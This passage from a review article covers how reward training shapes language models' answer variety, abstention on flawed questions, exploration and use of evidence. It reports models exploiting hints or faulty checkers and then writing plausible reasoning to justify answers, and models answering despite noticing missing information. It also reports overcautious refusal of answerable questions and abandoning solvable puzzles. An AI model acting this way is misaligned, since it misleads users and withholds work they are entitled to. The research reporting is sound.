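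Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and human writers might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from people in a small pilot, but didn't use them as a comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The similarity between companies' models doesn't show which stage of training is responsible either. It could come from the same web text, from raters with similar tastes, or from training on one another's outputs. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Using 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, they did find that reward models agreed less with the average human rating when people rated the answers about equally good. Some of that drop is statistical, because correlations tend to fall when the scores lie close together. But if a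 reward model does score two equally liked answers differently, a small β will magnify the difference.

### Whether other answers are still within reach

A model that always gives the same answer first may still produce others on request. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this to get around the collapse without retraining. For example, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five, each with its probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

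Schaeffer and colleagues tested simpler prompt changes on 15 models, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés. Variety, as measured by embeddings, rose with every change. With the strongest prompts, the share of classifiable answers that gave the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the estimated number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled.

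Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes made when a model is used cannot restore the variety that training removed. They tested this by making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. This made little difference on most tasks, but on all three summary tasks their figures show that variety roughly doubled while quality fell. On one set of news articles, the share of cases in which the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. The researchers did not test prompts that ask for variety.

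Training can also weaken a model's response to such requests. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained models to favour one side and explicitly asked them to answer from the other. The models could do this for most questions at the start, but as training went on, they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction.

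In most of these failures, the model could no longer tell which option matched the requested view. In a Llama model, a short round of training on that recognition task alone was enough to raise both recognition and steering from near zero to over 90%. The model mostly kept its trained preference when no view was requested.

The effect appeared with imitation, DPO and RLHF, so it isn't specific to reward. A weaker KL penalty made it worse in both DPO and RLHF. The experiment deliberately trained each model on one side of one kind of question, which is much more one-sided than the training of commercial chatbots. Models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they could no longer pick its option from a list.

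### How much of the sameness comes from reward

In Olmo 3, preference training and RL directly caused less than a quarter of the lost variety in stories. The Think and Instruct models each lost 63% of the base model's variety. Preference training and RL caused about 7 percentage points of that loss in Think and 14 in Instruct, or 11% and 22% of the total. Averaged over all 15 tasks, they caused no net loss in Think and 42% of the loss in Instruct.

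The indirect share could be much larger. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, learned to reason through RL, and OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4, one of the sources for Instruct. If reward had already narrowed the teachers' answers, a student that copied them would inherit the narrowing, which would then appear in the measurements as a loss from imitation. The same doubt applies to text-davinci-002.

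Training a model to imitate human answers need not make its answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides how often two of a model's answers match by how often two human answers match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people have. Before this training, three of four small models had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, the ratios were based on how similar two programs were and ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Training the models to imitate enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1, from above and below, on the programming problems.

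The examples a model imitates therefore matter more than imitation itself. A limited set of examples can also shape a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a stock story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

To measure the indirect share, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same prompts, with answers written by people, by a base model, by a teacher model before its own RL, or by the same teacher afterward. If only the models trained on the teacher's post-RL answers lost variety, much of the loss attributed to imitation would be due to reward. Until someone runs that comparison, the figures of 11% and 22% for stories cover only the direct effect, in one family of models trained without a reward model based on human preferences.

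## How rewards treat doubt, confusion and flawed questions

A tenant whose lease gives two conflicting dates needs a system that keeps examining the conflict, and would get little help from varied answers. Researchers can't observe confusion directly, but they can count behavior that goes with it, such as rechecking a step, backtracking, naming a contradiction or withholding an answer.

A model does not always do better by rechecking its work or withholding answers more often. Going back to a proof to try a skipped case is productive, but writing "wait" and redoing the same sum five times is only repetition. Similarly, "I don't know" is a correct reply to a question that lacks the information needed to answer it, but it is giving up if the question is sound and merely difficult.

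### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a checker pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is right with probability p earns p on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so even a 1% chance makes guessing worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs λ, guessing earns

p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% confident if λ = 1, 75% if λ = 3 and 90% if λ = 9. If the two dates in the lease seem equally likely, picking one gives an average reward of 0.5 without a penalty, but −1 with λ = 3.

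The GRPO formula turns these rewards into advantages. The table applies it to two groups of five attempts.

| Attempts in the group | Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 3 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 0 | +1.79 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 right, 3 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 1 | +1.57 | −0.67 | +0.45 |
| 3 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 0 | +0.73 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
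| 3 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 1 | +0.67 | −1.57 | −0.45 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer, so its advantage is negative when another attempt in the group succeeds and zero when none does. With a penalty of 1, training makes "I don't know" more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong and less likely on those it usually gets right.

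### Models that were stuck and answered anyway

Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized does not reliably make it abstain when unsure. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave eleven leading models questions with a stated penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. On medical questions, the models never chose "I don't know" in about 70,000 answers. The penalty had some effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% at the highest penalty.

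In one case, a DeepSeek model noted that a question about two salaries did not give one person's raise. It wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but answered 99,076.92. The researchers count this as wrong, although it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%.

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. On one hard puzzle, the version trained without a penalty wrote that it was stuck and then gave a wrong answer. Across its attempts at this puzzle, it was right 41% of the time and wrong 48%. A version trained with λ = 1 also wrote that it was getting nowhere, but ended with "I don't know". It abstained in 70% of its attempts and was wrong in 8%.

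The researchers say that the penalty created this self-monitoring language and that it never appears without the penalty. But in their example, the unpenalised model writes "I think I'm stuck here". The clear difference is in what the model did after writing that it was stuck.

The penalty also taught models to give up. The unpenalised model always solved one puzzle, but the λ = 10 version solved it in only 28% of attempts and abstained in the rest. In one abandoned attempt, the model ruled out its first assumption and then stopped, citing the time and complexity. In the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, the stated reason was time or effort in 59% of cases and a logical impasse in only 14%.

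The training set-up probably encouraged this. The researchers prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it could not reach a clear answer within about 4,000 tokens, and the penalty for exceeding the limit was half that for a wrong answer. At λ = 10, a model lost 5 points if it exceeded the limit and none if it gave up. The models could solve many of the puzzles they abandoned. When the researchers repeated the question after each "I don't know", up to 64 attempts in all, the λ = 1 model's share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

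A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a similar trade-off on competition mathematics.

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by only another 2.5 points, while reducing right answers by 19 points.

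Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above (1 + a)/2, which is 65% for a = 0.3. They too found that moderate values of a reduced false answers without severely hurting accuracy.

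A high penalty for wrong answers can make a model say "I don't know" far more often than would maximise its expected reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics, where it was right on 70% of the problems it answered. At a penalty of about 9, two runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of problems, although it could probably have answered the easiest ones with more than 90% confidence, enough to make answering worthwhile. In a single run at a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. Their analysis suggests that a model can stop answering because an update on one problem also shifts its choice on others, so "I don't know" can spread from hard problems to easy ones.

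### Questions with something missing

The puzzles and mathematics problems above all had answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made the first systematic study of how RL affects models' responses to questions that have none. They used a language model to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition.

In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The rest average 35 and 7/17, so the erased number was 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, in which case the erased number would be 37. A model trained only on sound problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

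Every question came with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know. After RL on about 40,000 valid problems, all four models tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, refused at most 2% of the deliberately flawed ones. In some cases, training had cut refusals by more than 80%.

Replacing a tenth of the training problems with flawed ones raised the refusal rate to 73–90% for three of the models, but only to 1% for the smallest. The effect carried over to factual questions, even though the training contained only mathematics. Accuracy on sound problems usually fell by no more than five points, but it fell by up to ten on one small test.

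In this training, a refusal earns a reward of 1 if the question is flawed and 0 otherwise, so a model earns nothing for saying it can't solve a sound problem. The reward also depends on correctly labelling which questions are flawed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the spoiled problems and judged 87% of the modifications correct. Some of the other problems may still have had answers, and training would then have penalised the model for finding them.

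Refusal is often not the most helpful reply. A lawyer reading the lease might ask whether the tenant had signed any later amendment, or explain which date applies under each clause. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, reward these replies separately. On a question with a missing premise, their method, ACA-RL, pays the following amounts:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
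| Asks for the missing information | 1.0 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the unknown | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| Answers and states the assumption it made | −0.3 |
| Answers with an invented value and does not say so | −1.0 |

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for doing more than refusing. Its 3-billion-parameter model receives 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. It receives a penalty of 1 for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question.

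The next table compares training with and without flawed questions. Tong and colleagues' score averages points for the kinds of reply listed above, and the other rows give the share of flawed questions that the model refused.

| Study | Starting model | Trained without flawed questions | Trained with flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 2% | 90% |
| Tong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 8.7 | 51.7 |
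| Tong and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 29.2 | 5.3 | 57.2 |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.4% | 4.4% | 68.1% |

In all three studies, training only on sound questions left models poor at handling flawed ones, and adding flawed questions largely repaired this. The evidence for finer distinctions is weaker. Tong and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for plain refusals, and it scored 48.7, only three points below ACA-RL. The test favours ACA-RL because it uses the same categories as that method's reward. Refusals appeared early in training, while asking questions and giving conditional answers increased more slowly.

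The repair also increased needless refusals and lowered accuracy. Liang and colleagues' final model answered "I don't know" to 20.4% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.5% for the version trained without flawed questions, and its accuracy was 57.2% instead of 67.5%. Without a penalty for needless refusals, the model refused 36.2% of the answerable questions. RL caused only part of the improvement, since imitating worked examples had already raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 51.9%.

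### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model that answers a flawed question may have missed the flaw, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by having a language model judge whether the reasoning mentions the missing information.

The study compared four versions of two reasoning models. One version received only a prompt to check first that nothing was missing. Another was trained with ordinary RL on a mix of sound and flawed questions. The last used the study's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, which requires the model to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it is not.

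| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Withheld an answer | Sound questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, ordinary RL | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
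| Qwen3 30B, ordinary RL | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The original models still answered about 60% of the questions in which they had noticed a gap. A prompt alone led them to withhold answers about as often as ordinary RL did, so they were already capable of withholding them.

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated cases where the model noticed a gap but answered anyway, partly because its format requires the model to stop once it has declared a question unanswerable. Qwen3 did not notice more gaps with Judge-Then-Solve than with the prompt, and it still missed more than a quarter of them. Each training run was done only once.

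### Outcome reward can lengthen deliberation

Models often deliberate longer after RL, which counts against the claim that reward discourages dwelling on a problem. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a base model trained with outcome rewards came to write much longer answers and re-examine its own steps. Later that year, Gandhi and colleagues found that RL helped a Qwen model, which already checked its work and backtracked, far more than a Llama model that rarely did so. When they first trained the Llama model on examples of those habits, RL improved it about as much as the Qwen model.

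In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, reflection words became ten times as common and the largest model's answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, although the researchers did not reward length. The model also had a separate thinking mode, which they switched off during training. To test how much of the accuracy gain came from this mode, they took the small part of the trained model's activations that best separated thinking from non-thinking mode and reset it to the original model's values. This removed 75% of the gain.

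They traced the change to the training signal because, among several answers to the same question, those with higher advantages tended to look more like the thinking mode. All the problems in this experiment had answers, so the results don't show whether the model would also deliberate more over a question that should stay open.

A model can deliberate at length without being in doubt. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models exploiting a hint or a faulty checker tended to settle on an answer early and then write plausible reasoning to support it.

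Training can also reduce hesitation without reducing persistence. Gu and colleagues trained their two models with ordinary RL on the mixture of sound and flawed questions, then tested them on hard but answerable mathematics. A language model counted 40% fewer unproductive hesitations in Qwen3's solutions and 28% fewer in DeepSeek's than before training. Both models also solved slightly more problems within eight attempts, so much of the lost hesitation was probably repetition.

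### Charging a model for length

Long reasoning takes a lot of computation, so developers sometimes subtract a penalty for length from the reward. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty of 0.0001 for each token beyond the first 200. Past that point, another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.1, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points.

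GRPO can give a small length penalty a large effect. Suppose five attempts at a problem all fail, after 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 tokens. Without a length penalty, the five rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With one, the rewards differ by at most 0.2, but dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.26, +0.63, 0, −0.63 and −1.26. The model learns to fail sooner on problems it cannot yet solve, and halving the penalty leaves these advantages unchanged.

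Tsvilodub and colleagues wanted to shorten reasoning without this side effect. They found that models needed only about the first quarter of their reasoning, at most, to notice that information was missing, but then continued anyway. In a comparison study, 83 people usually recognised unanswerable questions and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The researchers' reward, SURE, penalises only the reasoning after the model first mentions that something is missing:

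reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Accuracy is 1 if the model correctly answers a sound question or declines to answer a flawed one, and 0 otherwise.

SURE raised the abstention rate on flawed questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, according to the paper's results (its abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on sound questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under the ordinary length penalty. Reasoning on flawed questions shrank from 1,261 tokens to 591 with SURE and to 243 with the ordinary penalty. When a prompt stressed that the task was important, the SURE models lengthened their reasoning about three times as much as models trained with the ordinary penalty.

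Some of the improvement must have come simply from rewarding models for abstaining, not only from shorter reasoning. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and a third reward, based on accuracy alone, also improved abstention.

SURE can also discourage a model from working through a confusion. Suppose the model identifies the two dates in the lease in its 10th sentence, and would need 30 sentences to check every other clause. If it checks them all, it can give the right reply, and its reward is 0.67. If it stops after 12 sentences and says that the lease leaves the date open, its reward is 0.92 if that is true and 0.42 if it is not. Stopping early therefore has a higher expected reward unless the model estimates that another clause is more likely than not to settle the date. This assumes that the judge counts a conflict between clauses as missing information.

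Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by making the effect of length depend on the question. Their reward favours shorter attempts when a model fails to abstain on a flawed question, and mildly favours longer ones when it gets a sound question wrong. Their method requires knowing in advance which questions are flawed.

### Doubting and ending in doubt

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether a model that stops reporting a problem can still detect it. In one task, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it says the program has a bug, it must give an input that makes the program fail, and a checker tests that input. If it says the program is correct, the answer is not checked and always receives a fixed reward.

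One model's proposed inputs revealed the bug 73.5% of the time. If both replies carry a reward of 1, reporting a bug in a faulty program yields 0.735 on average, while calling the program correct always yields 1. To a first approximation, the remedy is to make the reward for a proven bug at least 1.36 times as large. At 1.29 times, training nearly eliminated bug reports, while at 2.7 times the model kept making them. At about four times, it overcorrected and accepted only 45% of the correct programs, down from 80% before RL.

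The researchers examined the internal activations of models trained on a similar task, which asked whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In ten of these models, training had almost eliminated the honest reply that it does not follow. Before RL, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to distinguish problems whose conclusion follows from those whose conclusion does not. After RL, when the two kinds were paired, the classifier still gave the problem whose conclusion follows a higher score in 92% to 99% of pairs. Most problems whose conclusion does not follow had shifted past the classifier's original cutoff, so the activations had changed, but they still contained the information needed for an honest reply.

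Reward for final answers mainly discourages models from ending in doubt. It can strengthen doubt during reasoning if that doubt leads to a right answer, much as RL in the key-and-hammer game made models switch tools more often when switching was the better choice. Length penalties are an exception, because they can discourage a model from continuing to puzzle over a problem even when doing so might succeed.

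Models can learn to end in uncertainty when rewarded for it, but the rewards for flawed questions all relied on someone identifying the flaws beforehand. Nobody would have flagged the zero in the shopkeeper's takings in advance.

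## How trained agents explore and respond to evidence that does not fit

An agent is a model that acts in steps and sees the result of each one. It could investigate the shopkeeper's missing Saturday by opening the bank records or emailing the staff, while a model that only answers questions could just mention it. An agent also has to explore within a single task, because what it learns depends on what it tries.

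### Exploring a game of combinations

In the video game Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. For example, fire and water make steam. The game has 720 elements, but only about one in 75 possible pairs produces anything. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave five models 500 turns each and compared their play with records from 29,493 human players.

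| Player | Average number of elements discovered in 500 turns |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The paper's abstract names only o1 as better than people, but by these figures DeepSeek-R1 also found twice as many elements as the average player. Developers trained both models with RL to reason at length before answering.

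Pan and colleagues estimated how far two motives explained each player's choices. One is uncertainty, which favours elements the player has seldom used. The other is empowerment, which favours elements that open up many further combinations. In this game "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Most models gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. A higher sampling temperature made the models choose seldom-used elements more often, but not those that open up many combinations, and their scores rose only moderately.

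The proposed cause is that ordinary models "think too fast". A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Its choices were most predictable from layer 1 and uncertainty showed up most strongly in layer 2, but empowerment showed up most strongly in layer 72. On this account, the model selects a pair before it has computed which pair is promising.

One of the researchers' experiments counts against the strict version of this account. When they switched off the internal feature that tracked empowerment, the model made fewer choices guided by empowerment, which could not happen if the early layers had already fixed the choice. Long written reasoning may still help because every word a model writes passes through all the layers again. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more than GPT-4o before each move, especially about past attempts and likely outcomes. The researchers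 consider the underlying cause unclear.

The models that explored best, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had been trained extensively with RL, which counts against the critics' claim that RL suppresses exploration. But they also differ from the other models in their base models and training data, and the weaker models had also been through preference training.

### Trying too few buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a slot-machine problem. The models had 50 presses to earn as much as possible from ten coloured buttons with different average payoffs. When they wrote out their reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of the buttons, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%.

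The models were not simply ignorant of better strategies. A standard one, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each option a score that includes a bonus for having been tried seldom:

score = average reward + C × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tries so far, n is the number of tries of that option, and C sets the size of the bonus. The player had won on half of 100 pulls of machine A and on neither of two pulls of machine B. With C = 0.5, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.76, so under this rule she tries B again.

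Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to calculate these scores and act on them. It identified the right button in nearly nine out of ten cases. In 64% of those cases, it then pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. It pressed the one it had identified in only 24%.

RL reduced this greediness. The researchers trained the smallest model on the rewards from its button presses, and after 30,000 updates the share of buttons it tried had risen by 12 percentage points, to about half. At 10,000 updates the share was lower than before training, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that RL increased greediness. When they added a reward of 1 for pressing an untried button, the share reached 70%.

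A second before-and-after comparison is less encouraging. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on slot-machine games of 50 pulls. Some learned by RL and others by imitating UCB. Both groups came close to UCB's average results, even in games six times as long. But the trained agents were more likely than the original models to stop exploring early and fail badly. Some agents rewarded for matching UCB's choices outscored UCB by permanently dropping an option after a few poor results.

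A better average can hide such failures. Suppose one agent always loses 10 coins compared with perfect play, while another loses 2 coins in nine games out of ten and 50 in the tenth. The second loses less on average, 6.8 coins, but far more in its worst games. Giving up on a machine also loses the player little in a short game. Ignoring machine B costs a fifth of a coin per pull, which is 10 coins over 50 pulls but 1,000 over 5,000.

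The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Schmied and colleagues counted the buttons a model pressed at least once, while Chen and colleagues checked whether it returned to an option after an unlucky result. An agent can try everything once and still abandon the best option too soon. Training by imitation produced the same weakness, so reward is not its only source.

### From an odd result to a test

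Dealing with an anomaly takes more than trying new things. The shopkeeper's agent must first notice the zero, then judge whether it is noise, such as a typing error. If it is not, the agent should revise its belief about what happened that Saturday, then choose a test that distinguishes between the remaining explanations.

Bayes' rule connects the last two steps. For two explanations A and B,

new odds of A to B = old odds × P(result if A) / P(result if B)

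Suppose the agent thinks the shop was equally likely to have been open with a broken till or closed. Card payments reach the bank on 99% of open days and 1% of closed days. If the bank shows payments for that Saturday, the odds that the shop was open rise from even to 99 to 1. Adding up the other Saturdays again would not change the odds, because the sum is the same under either explanation.

Machines have followed this procedure for two decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics. Adam formed rival hypotheses as logical statements and picked experiments that would discriminate between them. It then ran the experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. A language-model agent has no such procedure built in, so it must learn one in training or get one from its instructions.

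### What agents do with results they did not expect

The largest study of these steps is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to find something hidden, such as the layout of a circuit or the ions in a solution. A language model then labelled each step of a run as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, a change of belief or a commitment, and linked the steps that depended on one another.

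| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| Never changed a belief | 71% |
| Changed a belief because a result refuted it | 26% |
| Brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% does not mean that agents kept a refuted hypothesis in the other 74% of runs. In some of those runs, the agent's first hypothesis may have been right, or no evidence may have refuted it. Another reason for caution is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also did the labelling.

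The figure for unused evidence is harder to explain away, because it was 60% even on the tasks with something hidden to find, compared with 82% on the procedural ones. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in the same way whatever the task requires, although the gap between those figures suggests some adjustment. The researchers also started agents partway through a successful earlier run. One or two good steps helped on the procedural tasks, but on the harder ones the agents improved only when given almost the whole solution.

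Agents also misjudge how much their evidence has established. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) tested 12 models on Eleusis, a card game in which a hidden rule, such as "colours must alternate", decides which cards the game accepts. On each turn, a model plays a card, sees whether it is accepted, and states its best guess at the rule, along with its confidence in that guess. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

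Committing to a correct rule one turn earlier gains a point, and committing to a wrong one loses two, so a player should commit only when more than two-thirds sure. A model that is 80% sure but right only 20% of the time will commit and lose 1.4 points on average. Most models committed too early, but GPT-5.2 waited too long, an average of 3.5 turns after it had found the right rule.

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into interactive investigations to test whether agents can recognise a bad result. The agent proposes a topic and a study, reads the outcome, then chooses whether to repeat the study, move on or draw a conclusion. Some outcomes are false and contradict the original paper. The agent gets credit for spotting one if it immediately asks to repeat the study.

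Many models did little better than chance when Cui showed them the false results on their own and asked whether each was valid. During an investigation, the share of false results that led to a repeat could fall below 50%. Cui calls this cognitive tunnelling, and suggests that keeping up a coherent story over a long task makes models doubt results less.

The comparison with chance doesn't establish that much. Chance is 50% for a yes-or-no question, but an agent choosing at random among three next steps would repeat a study less than half the time. The agents also asked to repeat valid studies far less often than false ones. An agent that questions 30% of false results and almost no true ones tells them apart much better than chance, even though it misses most of the false ones.

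The false results were also designed to be plausible. Readers can reliably detect a plausible error only if they know the field well enough to find it surprising or can compare it with other results. The safeguard is to repeat an experiment when a lot depends on it, which the agents seldom did.

In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe related limits in a research-agent system they built and ran for three months on projects in more than ten fields. They report kinds of failure that were hard to fix by changing the instructions. Their system pairs each agent that produces a proposal, an experiment or a draft with a separate critic, which does not see the producer's working conversation and, where possible, runs on a different model. Humans still decide which results matter and can block any of them. This account is evidence of what the builders found they had to guard against, but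 it does not measure how often agents overlook anomalies.

### When prior knowledge overrides the data

An agent may ignore a result because it can't analyse the data or because it already has an answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, separate these causes better than any of the studies above. They took 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with a data file, and edited copies of the files. Some edits only shuffled and relabelled the data, some removed the evidence for the right answer, and some reversed that evidence so that the data supported another answer, for example by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect.

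Agents built on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was missing, only 35% of runs reported that the data could not settle the question, and 84% of those gave the original answer anyway. In one run, an agent looking for the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels noted that PECAM1 was not in the file, but still answered PECAM1 as "the only option left".

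This happened partly because the format required the agents to pick an option. When Zhang and Li let them answer that the data were insufficient, agents gave the unsupported answer less than half as often. The added option did not help with reversed data, which did support an answer. With reversed data, 61% of runs followed the data and 30% kept the original answer.

The researchers then took the ten questions that depended on particular genes and replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code, in both the questions and the data. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use what they already knew about those genes.

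| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the data when the evidence was reversed | 58% | 93% |
| Right on the original data, and also responded to both missing and reversed evidence | 39% | 69% |

Hiding the names hardly changed accuracy on the original data, so the agents were able to do the analysis. When the names were visible, they often relied on what they already knew instead of the result. Zhang and Li note that hiding names also removes other cues, so prior knowledge may not be the only cause.

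Keeping the familiar answer can be reasonable. Suppose an agent gives odds of 99 to 1 to a textbook fact, then sees data that are 20 times as likely if the fact is wrong as if it is right. The odds still favour the fact by 99 to 20, a probability of about 83%. A biologist in this position might suspect mislabelled samples, but would also mention the conflict. In most of the runs where the agent kept its original answer, it did not mention the conflict, so it failed the shopkeeper's test even if it was right to doubt the data.

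Other work also finds that strong expectations make models slower to respond to evidence that does not fit. OLMo-3 switched tools less readily in the key-and-hammer game when it had a strong prior for the usual tool. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also cite a study of the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which language models kept acting on familiar rules after the researchers had changed those rules.

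The scoring in Zhang and Li's experiment suggests how reward could make agents even more likely to ignore evidence that does not fit. When runs were graded against the original answers, a run that ignored reversed data scored higher than one that followed it in nearly nine out of ten comparisons. A language model judge had the same bias until the researchers told it to grade whether the answer followed from the data.

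Developers would normally train on ordinary data rather than reversed data, and there a correct answer earns the same outcome reward whether the agent remembers it or derives it. If an agent can get 83% of questions right from memory and 95% by analysis, looking at the data earns reward on only 12 more questions per hundred, and a penalty for length could cancel that gain. Training on questions with hidden names would make the incentive to look much stronger, because memory alone got only 27% of those right.

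### Comparing the same model before and after RL

None of these failures by itself shows that reward training is responsible. The agents' knowledge of genes came largely from text, and a model trained only to predict text might rely on it just as heavily. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues review earlier studies of agents whose knowledge conflicts with what they observe, and point out that none compares the same model before and after RL. The Little Alchemy, Eleusis and InquiTree experiments and the reversed-evidence test also lack this comparison, since they all used finished models. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute their agents' behaviour mainly to the "base model", by which they mean the finished model rather than the software around it, so their result can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL.

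One study does make the comparison for weighing evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 96,000 biological hypotheses that experiments had tested directly, such as whether a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. A model sees results from up to 16 related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-30B with RL on the reward

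reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

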